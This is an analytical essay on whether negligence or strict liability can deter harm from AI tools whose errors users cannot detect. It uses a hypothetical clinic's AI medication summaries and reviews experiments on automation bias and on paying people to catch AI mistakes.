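# Can Liability Deter Harms from AI Tools Whose Failures Users Cannot Detect?

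## How liability deters, and what it means for a failure to be undetectable

Accident liability law determines when someone who has been harmed, such as a patient injured by a surgeon, can collect money from the person or firm that caused the harm. People who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a motive to prevent it. This deterrence is a better reason to keep the system than compensating victims, which insurance can do much more cheaply. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

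AI tools can weaken that motive, because the people who rely on them often cannot tell when the tools have gone wrong. For example, a clinic might use an AI tool to draft a summary of each patient's medications. The clinic is the *user*, the person or organisation that uses the tool and acts on its output. The *developer* is the firm that builds the tool and decides how much to spend on its reliability. The patient is a *third party*, who neither built nor used the tool but suffers if a summary is wrong. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model with the same three parties: an expert user (the "operator"), such as a doctor or architect; an AI firm that invests privately in accuracy; and a client whom the expert may harm by acting on a plausible falsehood. The expert can check the output imperfectly and at a cost, but does not directly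 observe how accurate the system is.

### The accident model

In the simplest version of the theory only the injurer's precautions affect the risk. The injurer chooses an amount of care, x, which stands for money spent or the money value of effort. The probability of an accident at that level of care is p(x). It falls as x rises, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. H is the harm if the accident happens, so p(x)H is the *expected harm*. A 10 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss counts as $10,000, which is what someone who ran that risk over and over would lose on average each time. The best level of care for society, x*, is the one that minimises

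x + p(x)H,

the cost of precaution plus the expected harm that remains. At x* the last dollar of care saves exactly a dollar of expected harm.

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The last two columns show the injurer's expected costs under the two main liability rules.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
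| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best, because high care costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2 more. Without liability, the injurer takes no care, since care costs money and brings the injurer no benefit.

Under *strict liability*, injurers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Their costs then equal society's, so they choose moderate care, as society would. Under *negligence*, injurers pay only for harm that follows from taking less than *due care*, the level of precaution a court requires. If courts set due care at the moderate level, an injurer who reaches it spends 3 and owes nothing, while one who falls short faces an expected bill of 15. Nobody would take more than moderate care, because it already removes the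 liability.

So both rules lead people to take the same care, as the economist J. P. Brown first proved in 1973. But careful people still cause some accidents, and the injurer bears those losses under strict liability, while the victim bears them under negligence. A court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm, whereas one applying negligence has to determine the right level of care and how much care the defendant took, some of which it can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. How closely a doctor reads an AI summary before signing it off is probably similarly hard to observe. In practice, courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

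The best-known test of due care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand did not assign numbers to these variables. He reasoned that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours because the wartime harbour was busy and tugs were constantly moving barges during the short January days.

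Taken literally, the Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution removes the whole risk. In Shavell's table, high care costs 6 and the expected loss without care is 15, so the literal formula would wrongly require high care. The accident model compares the cost of each further step with the expected harm that step removes. This distinction is important for AI tools because a check may catch most errors or hardly any.

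Injurers decide not only how carefully to do a risky activity but also how much of it to do, which is called the *activity level*. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) uses drivers to show how the two rules differ in their effect on this second decision. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to an injured pedestrian, and so has no reason to count the pedestrian's risk when deciding whether to go for a drive, as the driver would under strict liability. Suppose, with the figures above, that an outing is worth 5 to the driver. It costs the driver 3 under negligence and 13 under strict liability, so under negligence the driver goes even though the outing costs society 13. For the clinic, care means checking the summaries, and the activity level is how many summaries it has the tool draft.

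### Three things a user may be unable to see

This account of deterrence assumes an injurer who knows the risk, can reduce it, and will have to pay if harm follows. Shavell mentions in passing that people who do not know the right level of care may take too little. With AI tools, that ignorance becomes the main problem, and "undetectable" can refer to quite different gaps in what a user knows.

One gap is the tool's error rate. A clinic that does not know it cannot work out p(x), and so cannot judge whether checking is worth the money or whether the tool is worth using at all. The clinic still faces the threat of damages, but multiplies it by the wrong probability. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that drivers know very little about how badly any particular victim would be hurt, and that their incentives would be largely the same if courts awarded rough averages. Similarly,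 a clinic can decide sensibly whether to check its summaries if it knows roughly how many are wrong, even if it does not know which ones. Often the developer knows that figure, or could find it out, while the buyer cannot observe it; the tool then has *hidden quality*. A small buyer learns the rate slowly from experience. A practice that runs 200 summaries a year, with a tool that makes a harmful error once in 1,000, would meet one such error every five years on average.

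A user may know a tool's error rate and still be unable to tell whether a particular output is wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a clinical summary that lists an old prescription as current, which looks the same as a prescription that really is current. Omissions are even harder to detect because they leave nothing on the page to question. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries from a tool that was being scaled up nationally in the United States. The comments were generally positive. They could include only the inaccuracies the physicians noticed, and among these, missing or confusing information was reported more often than invented facts, although one summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing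 of the aortic valve to "severe".

If checking does not find errors, p(x) stays the same however much the user spends on care, so the level of care that minimises x + p(x)H is zero, however large the penalty. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin makes the same point using the Hand formula in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. If a hospital buys a tool because it picks up patterns in scans that no human eye can see, verifying its findings is beyond a clinician's senses, and the burden B "effectively approaches infinity". In less extreme cases, such as a medication summary, the burden is finite because someone who read the patient's whole record would find most discrepancies. But that may take almost as much work as writing the summary by hand, which would leave little reason to own the tool.

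A failure can also remain undetectable after it has caused harm. A patient on the wrong dose gets worse, and nobody can tell whether the summary was the cause. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor rather than as a doctor's tool, but the same problem arises with both. The medical record may not distinguish an error by the AI from the patient's failure to follow instructions or the natural course of the disease. Injurers may therefore not pay for all the harm they cause. If they pay for only a fraction q of it, their expected liability falls from p(x)H to q·p(x)H, which weakens their motive to take care. The legal standard of proof can make the drop abrupt. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that the defendant caused the loss exceeds 50 per cent. As Shavell notes, an injurer who knows that this probability will always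 fall below the threshold has no motive to reduce the risk.

A user can face any one of these problems without the others. A lawyer may not know how often a tool invents court cases but can still look up each citation in about a minute. A hospital may know a scanner's error rate precisely from published trials but be unable to tell which scans are wrong. One problem can also worsen another. If nobody traces a harm to the tool, nobody sues over the tool, and users lose one of the few ways they might learn its true error rate.

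### The clinic in numbers

Suppose the clinic uses AI to draft 10,000 medication summaries a year. One in 1,000 contains an error that causes $100,000 of harm to a patient. That makes ten harmful errors and $1 million of expected harm a year, or $100 per summary. A staff member can check a summary against the record for $6, the *checking cost*, k, so checking all of them costs $60,000 a year.

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The rate of 1 in 1,000 counts only errors that do harm. Errors of any kind are far more common, or were in older models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which Williams and colleagues found invented content in 42 per cent of GPT-4's summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47 per cent, with low potential harm on average. The $6 is probably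 too low for a thorough review. In a small experiment in *CARE* (2026), a paper on software that flags what medical summaries leave out, three clinicians took a little over 11 minutes per document to read the source and the summary, mark what was missing and edit the text. If a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, $6 buys three minutes. A review of 11.4 minutes costs about $23, or $228,000 a year for the whole clinic.

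In the easy case, checking finds 80 per cent of the harmful errors. This share is the *detection rate*, m. The clinic catches eight of the ten errors and prevents $800,000 of harm for $60,000. Checking would still be worthwhile at $228,000. In the model, x rises from $0 to $6 per summary, p falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the total x + p(x)H falls from $100 to $26.

Either rule leads the clinic to check. Under strict liability, it can pay $1 million a year in damages, or spend $60,000 on checking and pay $200,000 for the two errors that checking misses. Under negligence, a court applying the Hand formula would compare the $6 burden of each check with the $80 of expected harm it prevents, and would hold that due care includes checking. The clinic then spends $60,000 and owes no damages, and the patients bear the remaining $200,000 in harm. Without liability, the clinic could save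 $60,000 by skipping the checks, though its staff might well do some out of concern for their patients or the clinic's reputation.

Much of liability's appeal is that it gets this result without a regulator having to test the tool, approve it or restrict its use. Most of its administrative costs also arise only after harm has occurred, while *ex ante prevention* (testing, approval, required safeguards, limits on use) costs money for harmless tools too. Some people conclude that the law should regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay in full for the harm, whether they would actually be sued, and what each system costs to run. The easy case assumes that the clinic knows the risk, can pay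 for the harm and is certain to be sued. None of this may be true of a real clinic using a tool whose errors it cannot see, so society may still need prevention in advance even if the law makes users pay.

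## Negligence and strict liability when the user cannot see the error

In the easy case, the clinic checked its summaries because checking found 80 per cent of the harmful errors. If checking finds far fewer, the threat of damages may no longer make checking worthwhile, and the choice of liability rule starts to matter a great deal.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that an output contains a harmful error, and D the damages the user expects to pay for each such error that gets through. An unchecked output then costs the user pD on average. A checked output costs k for the check, plus (1 − m)pD for the errors the check misses. Checking is cheaper only if

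m × p × D > k.

In other words, damages per error must exceed k/(mp). For the clinic, a check costs $6 and one summary in 1,000 contains a harmful error, which gives these thresholds:

| Detection rate (m) | Damages per error above which checking pays | Expected damages per unchecked summary at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $7,500 | $7.50 |
| 50% | $12,000 | $12 |
| 5% | $120,000 | $120 |
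| 1% | $600,000 | $600 |
| 0.1% | $6 million | $6,000 |

As m approaches zero, the threshold for checking rises without limit, and the clinic would stop using the tool long before damages reached it. Suppose an AI draft saves a staff member 15 minutes, worth $30. With a detection rate of 5 per cent, the clinic gives up the tool once damages pass $30,000 per error, because expected damages per draft then exceed the $30 saving. Checking would become worthwhile only at $120,000 per error. In general, damages can make a user check only if the tool is worth more than k/m per output to that user. That minimum is $7.50 when checking finds 80 per cent of errors and $120 when it finds 5 per cent.

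Giving up the tool may be the right outcome, because a summary that saves $30 and causes $100 of expected harm is not worth producing. But if a legislature tried to force users to check by setting damages far above the actual harm, it would also deter uses worth more than the harm they caused.

### The clinic with a detection rate of 5 per cent

Suppose that checking finds only 5 per cent of the clinic's ten harmful errors a year and that no better check is available. Checking then catches one error every two years, which prevents $50,000 of harm a year but costs $60,000.

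Under negligence, a court that had these figures would conclude that due care does not require checking, because each check costs $6 and prevents only $5 of expected harm. The clinic would owe nothing, and its patients would bear $1 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the clinic still wouldn't check, because it would pay $1 million a year without checks and $1,010,000 with them ($60,000 for the checks and $950,000 for the errors they miss).

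Both rules produce the best level of checking, which here is none. They differ in who bears the $1 million, and that affects how much the clinic uses the tool.

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 summaries cover short records, where a draft saves $30 of staff time, and 2,000 cover long records, where it saves an hour, or $120. Under negligence, the clinic uses the tool for every summary, which saves $480,000 a year in staff time but causes patients $1 million in harm. Under strict liability, each summary the tool drafts costs the clinic $100 in expected damages, so the clinic uses the tool only for long records and has staff write the rest. Harm from the tool falls to $200,000 a year, and the clinic spends $240,000 more on staff time.

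This is the activity-level effect from Shavell's 1980 article, and it provides nearly all the deterrence when the error is undetectable. The result rests on the strong assumptions that the parties care only about expected values, the legal system costs nothing to run, and courts judge care correctly. It also matters whether the victims are strangers to the injurer, like the pedestrians in Shavell's driving example, or its customers, like restaurant-goers who risk food poisoning. Under negligence, restaurant-goers who know the risk treat it as part of the price and buy the right number of meals, while those who underestimate it eat out too much. Under strict liability, their beliefs about the risk do not matter, because the price already includes it and they will receive compensation.

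Patients are customers, but few of them can know which software drafted their medication list or how often it makes mistakes, so under negligence the clinic probably uses the tool too much. Shavell adds that misjudging a risk still does damage under strict liability if money cannot make up for the harm, as with a death, which is an important qualification in medicine.

Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, as when a patient reads the summary and notices a drug they stopped taking last year. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss. This is a fairly minor objection to strict liability for medication summaries, because the clinic controls most of the risk and patients already have reason to avoid the wrong drug.

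A more serious problem is that the staff who write summaries by hand also make mistakes. If they make a harmful error once in 2,000 summaries, taking a short record away from the AI tool prevents $50 of expected harm instead of $100. That is still more than the $30 saved by using the tool. But suppose the staff made harmful errors as often as the tool. If the clinic were strictly liable for the tool's errors but liable for its staff's errors only when they were negligent, it would move work from the tool to the staff without making anyone safer.

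### If the clinic has the error rate wrong

Suppose the clinic now believes that one summary in 100,000 does harm, when the true rate is still one in 1,000. Under strict liability it expects to pay $10,000 a year, or $1 per summary, which is far less than the tool saves on even a short record, so it uses the tool for all 10,000 summaries. It would not check them even if checking found 80 per cent of errors, because it would expect each $6 check to save only 80 cents. Its true expected liability is $1 million a year, but this does not affect what it does until claims start to arrive.

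Strict liability might still help by giving the clinic a reason to find out the true error rate. Shavell (1992) analysed this motive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, strict liability leads injurers to acquire the socially optimal amount of information, but whether negligence does so depends on the details of the rule. In Shavell's analysis the injurer is unsure how severe an accident would be, but the reasoning is much the same for a clinic that is unsure how often errors occur.

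Suppose the clinic thinks there is one chance in twenty that the tool's error rate is 1 in 1,000, and that otherwise it is 1 in 100,000. As before, checking finds 80 per cent of errors. The clinic expects $5.95 of harm per summary, and a $6 check would prevent only $4.76 of that, so it does not check. If a test could reveal the true rate in advance, the clinic would check only if the rate was high, and would then cut its costs from $100 to $26 per summary. One chance in twenty of saving $74 is worth $3.70 per summary, or $37,000 a year. Under strict liability the clinic bears all the costs, so it would pay up to $37,000 for the test, which is what the test is worth to society.

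Under negligence, the value of the test to the clinic depends on what courts expect it to have known:

- Courts might judge the clinic on the information it had. An ignorant clinic then has no duty to check and owes nothing, while a clinic that discovers a high error rate has to start spending $6 per summary. The test is worth less than nothing to it. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), describes the same temptation for an AI creator who avoids buying a bug-detection tool so that nobody can complain about unrepaired bugs.
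- Courts might instead judge every clinic as if it had known the true rate. An ignorant clinic then faces one chance in twenty of owing $100 per summary, and an informed one faces one chance in twenty of paying $6 for a check. The test is worth $47,000 a year to the clinic, which is more than its value to society. The extra $10,000 is the expected harm from errors that checking misses, which falls on patients once the clinic has taken due care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute the general point, that negligence can make people spend too much on information, to another 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell.

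If checking finds only 5 per cent of errors, the test is worth nothing to the clinic under either version of negligence, because due care never includes checking. Under strict liability the test is still worth $28,000 a year, because a clinic that learned the error rate was high would stop using the tool for short records. Strict liability is therefore clearly better than negligence at getting users to learn about errors they cannot catch.

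The result behind this advantage assumes that injurers are risk-neutral and uninsured. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when insurance is available, risk-averse injurers may prefer to stay ignorant, because they can buy cover priced for the average risk, whereas learning the truth might reveal that they are a bad risk. The clinic must also have some doubt about the rate, because if it is certain that the rate is 1 in 100,000, it will not pay for a test.

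The test may also cost too much. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 1,000, the clinic would have to review about 3,000 summaries and find none. At $23 per thorough review, that is nearly $70,000, almost twice what the answer is worth in a year, and the answer may go out of date when the developer updates the model. A developer could run one such test for all its customers. Sarel argues that liability for failing to gather information should fall on whoever can gather it most cheaply, and suggests that an algorithm's creator can most cheaply find out how it works. Users who have to guess the risk may also be too cautious. Sarel notes that liability for unknown risks can have a chilling effect, and a clinic that fears liability might drop a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

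### Foreseeability

Economic models treat negligence as a comparison of costs, but courts also ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that when AI tools advise people, the answer will often be no.

Selbst distinguishes AI that copies a human ability from AI that tries to exceed one. A self-driving car's vision system either recognises a bus or doesn't, and anyone watching can tell which. Security software that learns what normal network traffic looks like is harder to check. If an intruder was already inside the network when the software learned, it will treat the intruder's traffic as normal, and a technician has no independent standard to check it against. Even a bad outcome may not show whether a personalised treatment recommendation was wrong, since the patient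 might have done worse on a different treatment.

Selbst argues that, with tools like these, a court can sensibly judge only the decision to use AI. If that decision was reasonable, holding the user negligent for missing an error that no human could detect would amount to strict liability. In many cases this leaves "strict liability or no liability with no in-between", and Selbst expects courts to prefer no liability. AI might then reduce the total number of injuries while leaving most of the people it does injure with no claim against the user. Selbst is mainly concerned with compensation, but the argument also applies to deterrence, as in the case of the clinic that owes nothing at a 5 per cent detection rate.

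Such errors are foreseeable under existing doctrine, because a hospital knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong and roughly how patients will be hurt. But as Selbst points out, a doctor cannot use this general knowledge to decide which recommendation to reject. This limits how much a more generous test of foreseeability could help plaintiffs. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, objects to treating a harm as unforeseeable merely because the AI caused it in a novel or obscure way, and would have courts use broad categories that favour plaintiffs to decide whether a duty of care exists. But Abungu is mainly concerned with developers, and would still have courts look closely at the facts when deciding whether a defendant breached the duty. A user who had no worthwhile precaution to take would probably escape liability at that stage.

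Selbst sees two ways negligence law might become effective again. One is to build models that people can interpret. Rich Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia and found that it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthma patients notice breathing problems early and get emergency treatment, but a doctor would know not to treat them as low-risk. Interpretability helps doctors catch such errors only when the pattern conflicts with something they already know. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.

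Users can also learn from experience. Clinicians at Duke's hospitals who used an AI tool to detect sepsis developed a feel for it over time, and what practitioners learn this way can become part of the standard of care. Selbst doubts this will happen often enough without legislation, because companies keep failures secret, tools behave differently in different settings, and the technology changes quickly.

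Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is much more optimistic about the common law. Dickinson argues that general principles such as redress for harm have worked for new technologies since the printing press, and that legislatures acting early tend to lock in bad rules and protect established firms. That is a good reason to be wary of detailed AI statutes, but Selbst's worry about secrecy remains, since judges can adapt only to failures that somebody has revealed.

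Selbst's argument is strongest for tools that detect what people cannot, but many current uses of AI produce output that people can check. Someone with the patient's record and enough time can tell whether a medication summary is accurate. A clinic that relied on a quick check that caught 5 per cent of errors could therefore be found negligent if a $23 review would have caught 80 per cent, because that review would have prevented $80 of expected harm. The clinic would avoid a finding of negligence only if no better check was worth its cost.

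### When courts misjudge the value of checking

To set due care for the clinic, a court needs to know m, p and k, and it may get any of them wrong. Suppose checking finds 5 per cent of errors but the court believes it finds 80 per cent. The court will then require checks, and the clinic will comply because $60,000 of checks removes $1 million of liability. The checks prevent $50,000 of harm, less than they cost, and patients bear the other $950,000. The clinic would comply even if each check cost $25 and found nothing, because the tool would still save it $30 on a short record.

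A court can also require too little. If it believes the errors are invisible when checking would find 80 per cent of them, the clinic will not check, and $800,000 of preventable harm a year will continue. Overestimating the cost of a precaution has the same effect. In Sarel's example, a lawyer could spend $50 on double-checking ChatGPT to reduce a $1,000 loss to $800. A court that wrongly put the cost at $500 would not find the lawyer careless for failing to check, so the lawyer would not check.

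It is hard to say which mistake will be more common. Selbst expects AI errors to look unforeseeable, which favours the user. Htin expects hindsight to work against the defendant. When nobody can explain how a model failed, a court may reason that someone must have neglected a precaution because harm occurred. The type of error probably matters. A wrong dose looks obvious when a lawyer puts the summary next to the correct record, even if it was one line among thousands that week, but a subtle misreading of a scan may still look excusable years later.

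As Shavell points out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, people who are uncertain what a court will decide may take more than due care to reduce the chance of being wrongly found negligent. They have reason to put this effort into precautions a court can see, such as a signature on every summary, rather than into closer reading. Strict liability avoids this problem because it gives the clinic a reason to improve every kind of care that reduces harm, whether or not a court could observe it.

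Records can also count against the user. Selbst cites work by Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely on software that warns doctors about dangerous drug interactions. The software often produces so many warnings that doctors ignore them or switch them off, and it logs that they did.

### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think it is unfair as well as ineffective to require people to oversee systems they cannot effectively oversee. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Htin applies the idea to negligence, arguing that if the law requires a task people cannot reliably perform, simply operating the system becomes a breach of duty, and the operator becomes a "liability sponge" for defects in the system's design.

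Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin also describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

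The difficulty in the Uber case was staying alert for hours while a mostly reliable system did the driving. The error itself was not really invisible, since a driver can see a pedestrian. Selbst treats staying alert as a separate problem and sees two defensible responses. Courts can require extraordinary attention, which will lead fewer people to use the technology, or require only what an average person can manage, which will leave more victims uncompensated. The rule for checking involves the same trade-off, because the clinic will stop using the tool if the required check costs more than the tool saves.

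One reply to the crumple-zone objection is that users decide more than whether to accept a particular output. The clinic chose to use this tool over its competitors, to use it for medication lists as well as appointment letters, and to run it 10,000 times a year. These choices affect the harm even if nobody at the clinic can spot an error. The clinic can also make errors easier to find. Htin would hold organisations negligent if they put a person in charge of an AI system without designing the work to suit human abilities, for example by showing when the model is uncertain and training staff on how it fails. If linking each drug in a summary to its source in the record cost $3 per summary and raised the detection rate from 5 to 50 per cent, a $6 check would become well worth making, and a court could reasonably require both.

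The reply works much better for organisations than for their employees. A nurse whose manager tells her to approve 60 summaries a day did not choose the tool, the task or the workload, and making her pay personally would change none of them. The reply also works better under strict liability than under negligence. A court could in principle find the clinic negligent for using the tool on short records at all, since giving it up there would cost $30 per summary and avoid $100 of expected harm. But the court would need to know the tool's true error rate and its value for each kind of record. Under strict liability the clinic works this out for itself, and it can pay for the harm without a court finding anyone at fault.

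Even so, the clinic needs a roughly accurate estimate of the error rate to make these choices well. If it believes the rate is 1 in 100,000, it will pick the wrong tool, use it for the wrong records and see no reason to redesign its checks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on crimes committed through AI agents, proposes holding users strictly liable only for "common knowledge risks". A similar limit in accident law would confine strict liability to the risks that users are best placed to weigh, but it would also remove their incentive to investigate other risks.

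## How well users detect AI errors, and whether penalties help

The clinic's response to liability depends on how often it believes its tool errs, the share of errors its checks find (m) and the cost of a check (k). The clinic's figures are hypothetical, but experiments give a rough idea of realistic values. A few experiments also tested whether people catch more errors when they earn money for being right or lose it for being wrong.

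### How many wrong answers people catch

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, with links to the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the AI's help.

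The published counts also show that the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own. After seeing the system's wrong answers, they kept 31 of their 48 correct answers and corrected none of the other 44. Their accuracy on these decisions fell from 52 per cent to 34 per cent.

That 34 per cent is the product of how often the physicians could find the right answer themselves (52 per cent) and how often they then trusted it over the tool's (65 per cent). Fear of damages might raise the second figure, but even physicians who always trusted their own correct answers would have caught only 52 per cent of the errors, unless the threat also made them work harder on the question. The physicians had an advantage over clinic staff reading a finished summary, because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But clinic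 staff can check the patient's record.

People without specialist training did worse on general puzzles. Shaw and Nave, who call the problem "cognitive surrender", gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. 121 people worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that was randomly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 80 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong, though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles.

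Training does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions that included deliberate, serious errors. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians who received the flawed advice did significantly worse.

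In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 observations, or 0.6 per cent. The tool therefore rarely misled the pathologists, but this figure does not measure how many of its errors they caught, because the denominator includes all the observations in which the AI was right.

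Making errors easier to see is difficult. Linking each drug in a summary to its source in the record might raise m, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians had links of this kind. They kept their own right answer over the AI's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no link supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a link did. The questions in those 23 cases were probably harder too, so the links may not explain the whole gap. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not fix the problem.

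Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid online workers judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were true. On sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence, workers who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for unaided workers. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

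### What people believe about the error rate

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how far beliefs can be from the truth. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

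In the second experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI got 28 per cent of the questions right, and their confidence averaged 30 out of 100. People with AI got 10 per cent right, and their confidence averaged 76. If that confidence is treated as a probability, they expected to be wrong about a quarter of the time, but they were wrong about nine times in ten. They declined to answer only 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17 per cent for people without AI.

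Their trust was understandable, since the chatbots they use every day are usually right and the researchers had picked questions to break that pattern. A clinic is in much the same position when a tool that writes excellent appointment letters starts writing medication lists. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong chatbot answers rose, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

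### Paying people to be right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the case for liability, which also holds people accountable for results.

Two recent sets of experiments tested financial incentives for people using language models. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers without the incentive, then with it.

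| Experiment | Incentive | No AI | Wrong AI advice available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Gain or lose $0.10 per answer | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | The same, with a reminder before each question | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer, plus feedback | 42% → 64% | 31% → 46% |

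In all three experiments, the incentive raised accuracy among people who had wrong AI advice available, but they still did worse than people with the same incentive and no AI. In the experiment in the first row, participants with AI declined 2 per cent of questions and lost about 6 cents a question on average, although declining every question would have cost them nothing.

Some of the improvement on the film questions probably came from using the AI less. With money at stake, people asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. This is a change in activity level, like the clinic keeping short records away from its tool, and it doesn't require the ability to spot a bad answer. People also seem to have become more willing to reject advice they had seen. In a fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the incentive still raised correct answers from 7 to 14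 per cent.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, gives the best evidence that incentives can improve detection itself. With incentives, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 20 per cent. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92 per cent, up from 88), so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more suspicious.

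This result may not carry over to liability, for two reasons. First, participants received feedback after every answer as well as money, and the experiment did not separate the two. A clinic gets no such feedback if nobody traces a patient's decline to a summary. Second, extra effort helps more on some tasks than on others. On the puzzles, people working without AI went from 42 to 64 per cent with the incentive and feedback. The incentive did little for people without AI on the film questions, where someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform cannot work it out by trying harder. Penalties are therefore likely to raise m for a medication summary, where a diligent reader can find the answer, but to do little for a pattern in a scan that no clinician can see.

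Jain and colleagues found that money helped less. They offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 per cent right. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about, unaided workers' accuracy rose from 67.3 to 68.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61 to 67 per cent, though this gain was only just statistically significant. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much with or without the bonus.

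### When penalties make people do the wrong kind of work

Over-reliance can be a rational response to the cost of effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can accept an AI's answer or do the work themselves. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right, P_H the chance that the person would be right, λ the cost of the person's effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. The person accepts the AI's answer if

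P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

So people defer to the AI even when they would do slightly better themselves, because the improvement is not worth the effort. A larger penalty shrinks the last term but never removes it. Suppose again that the clinic's tool makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 summaries and its staff in one of every 2,000, and that writing a short record by hand costs $30 more. The clinic then has reason to write it by hand only if γ + β exceeds $60,000.

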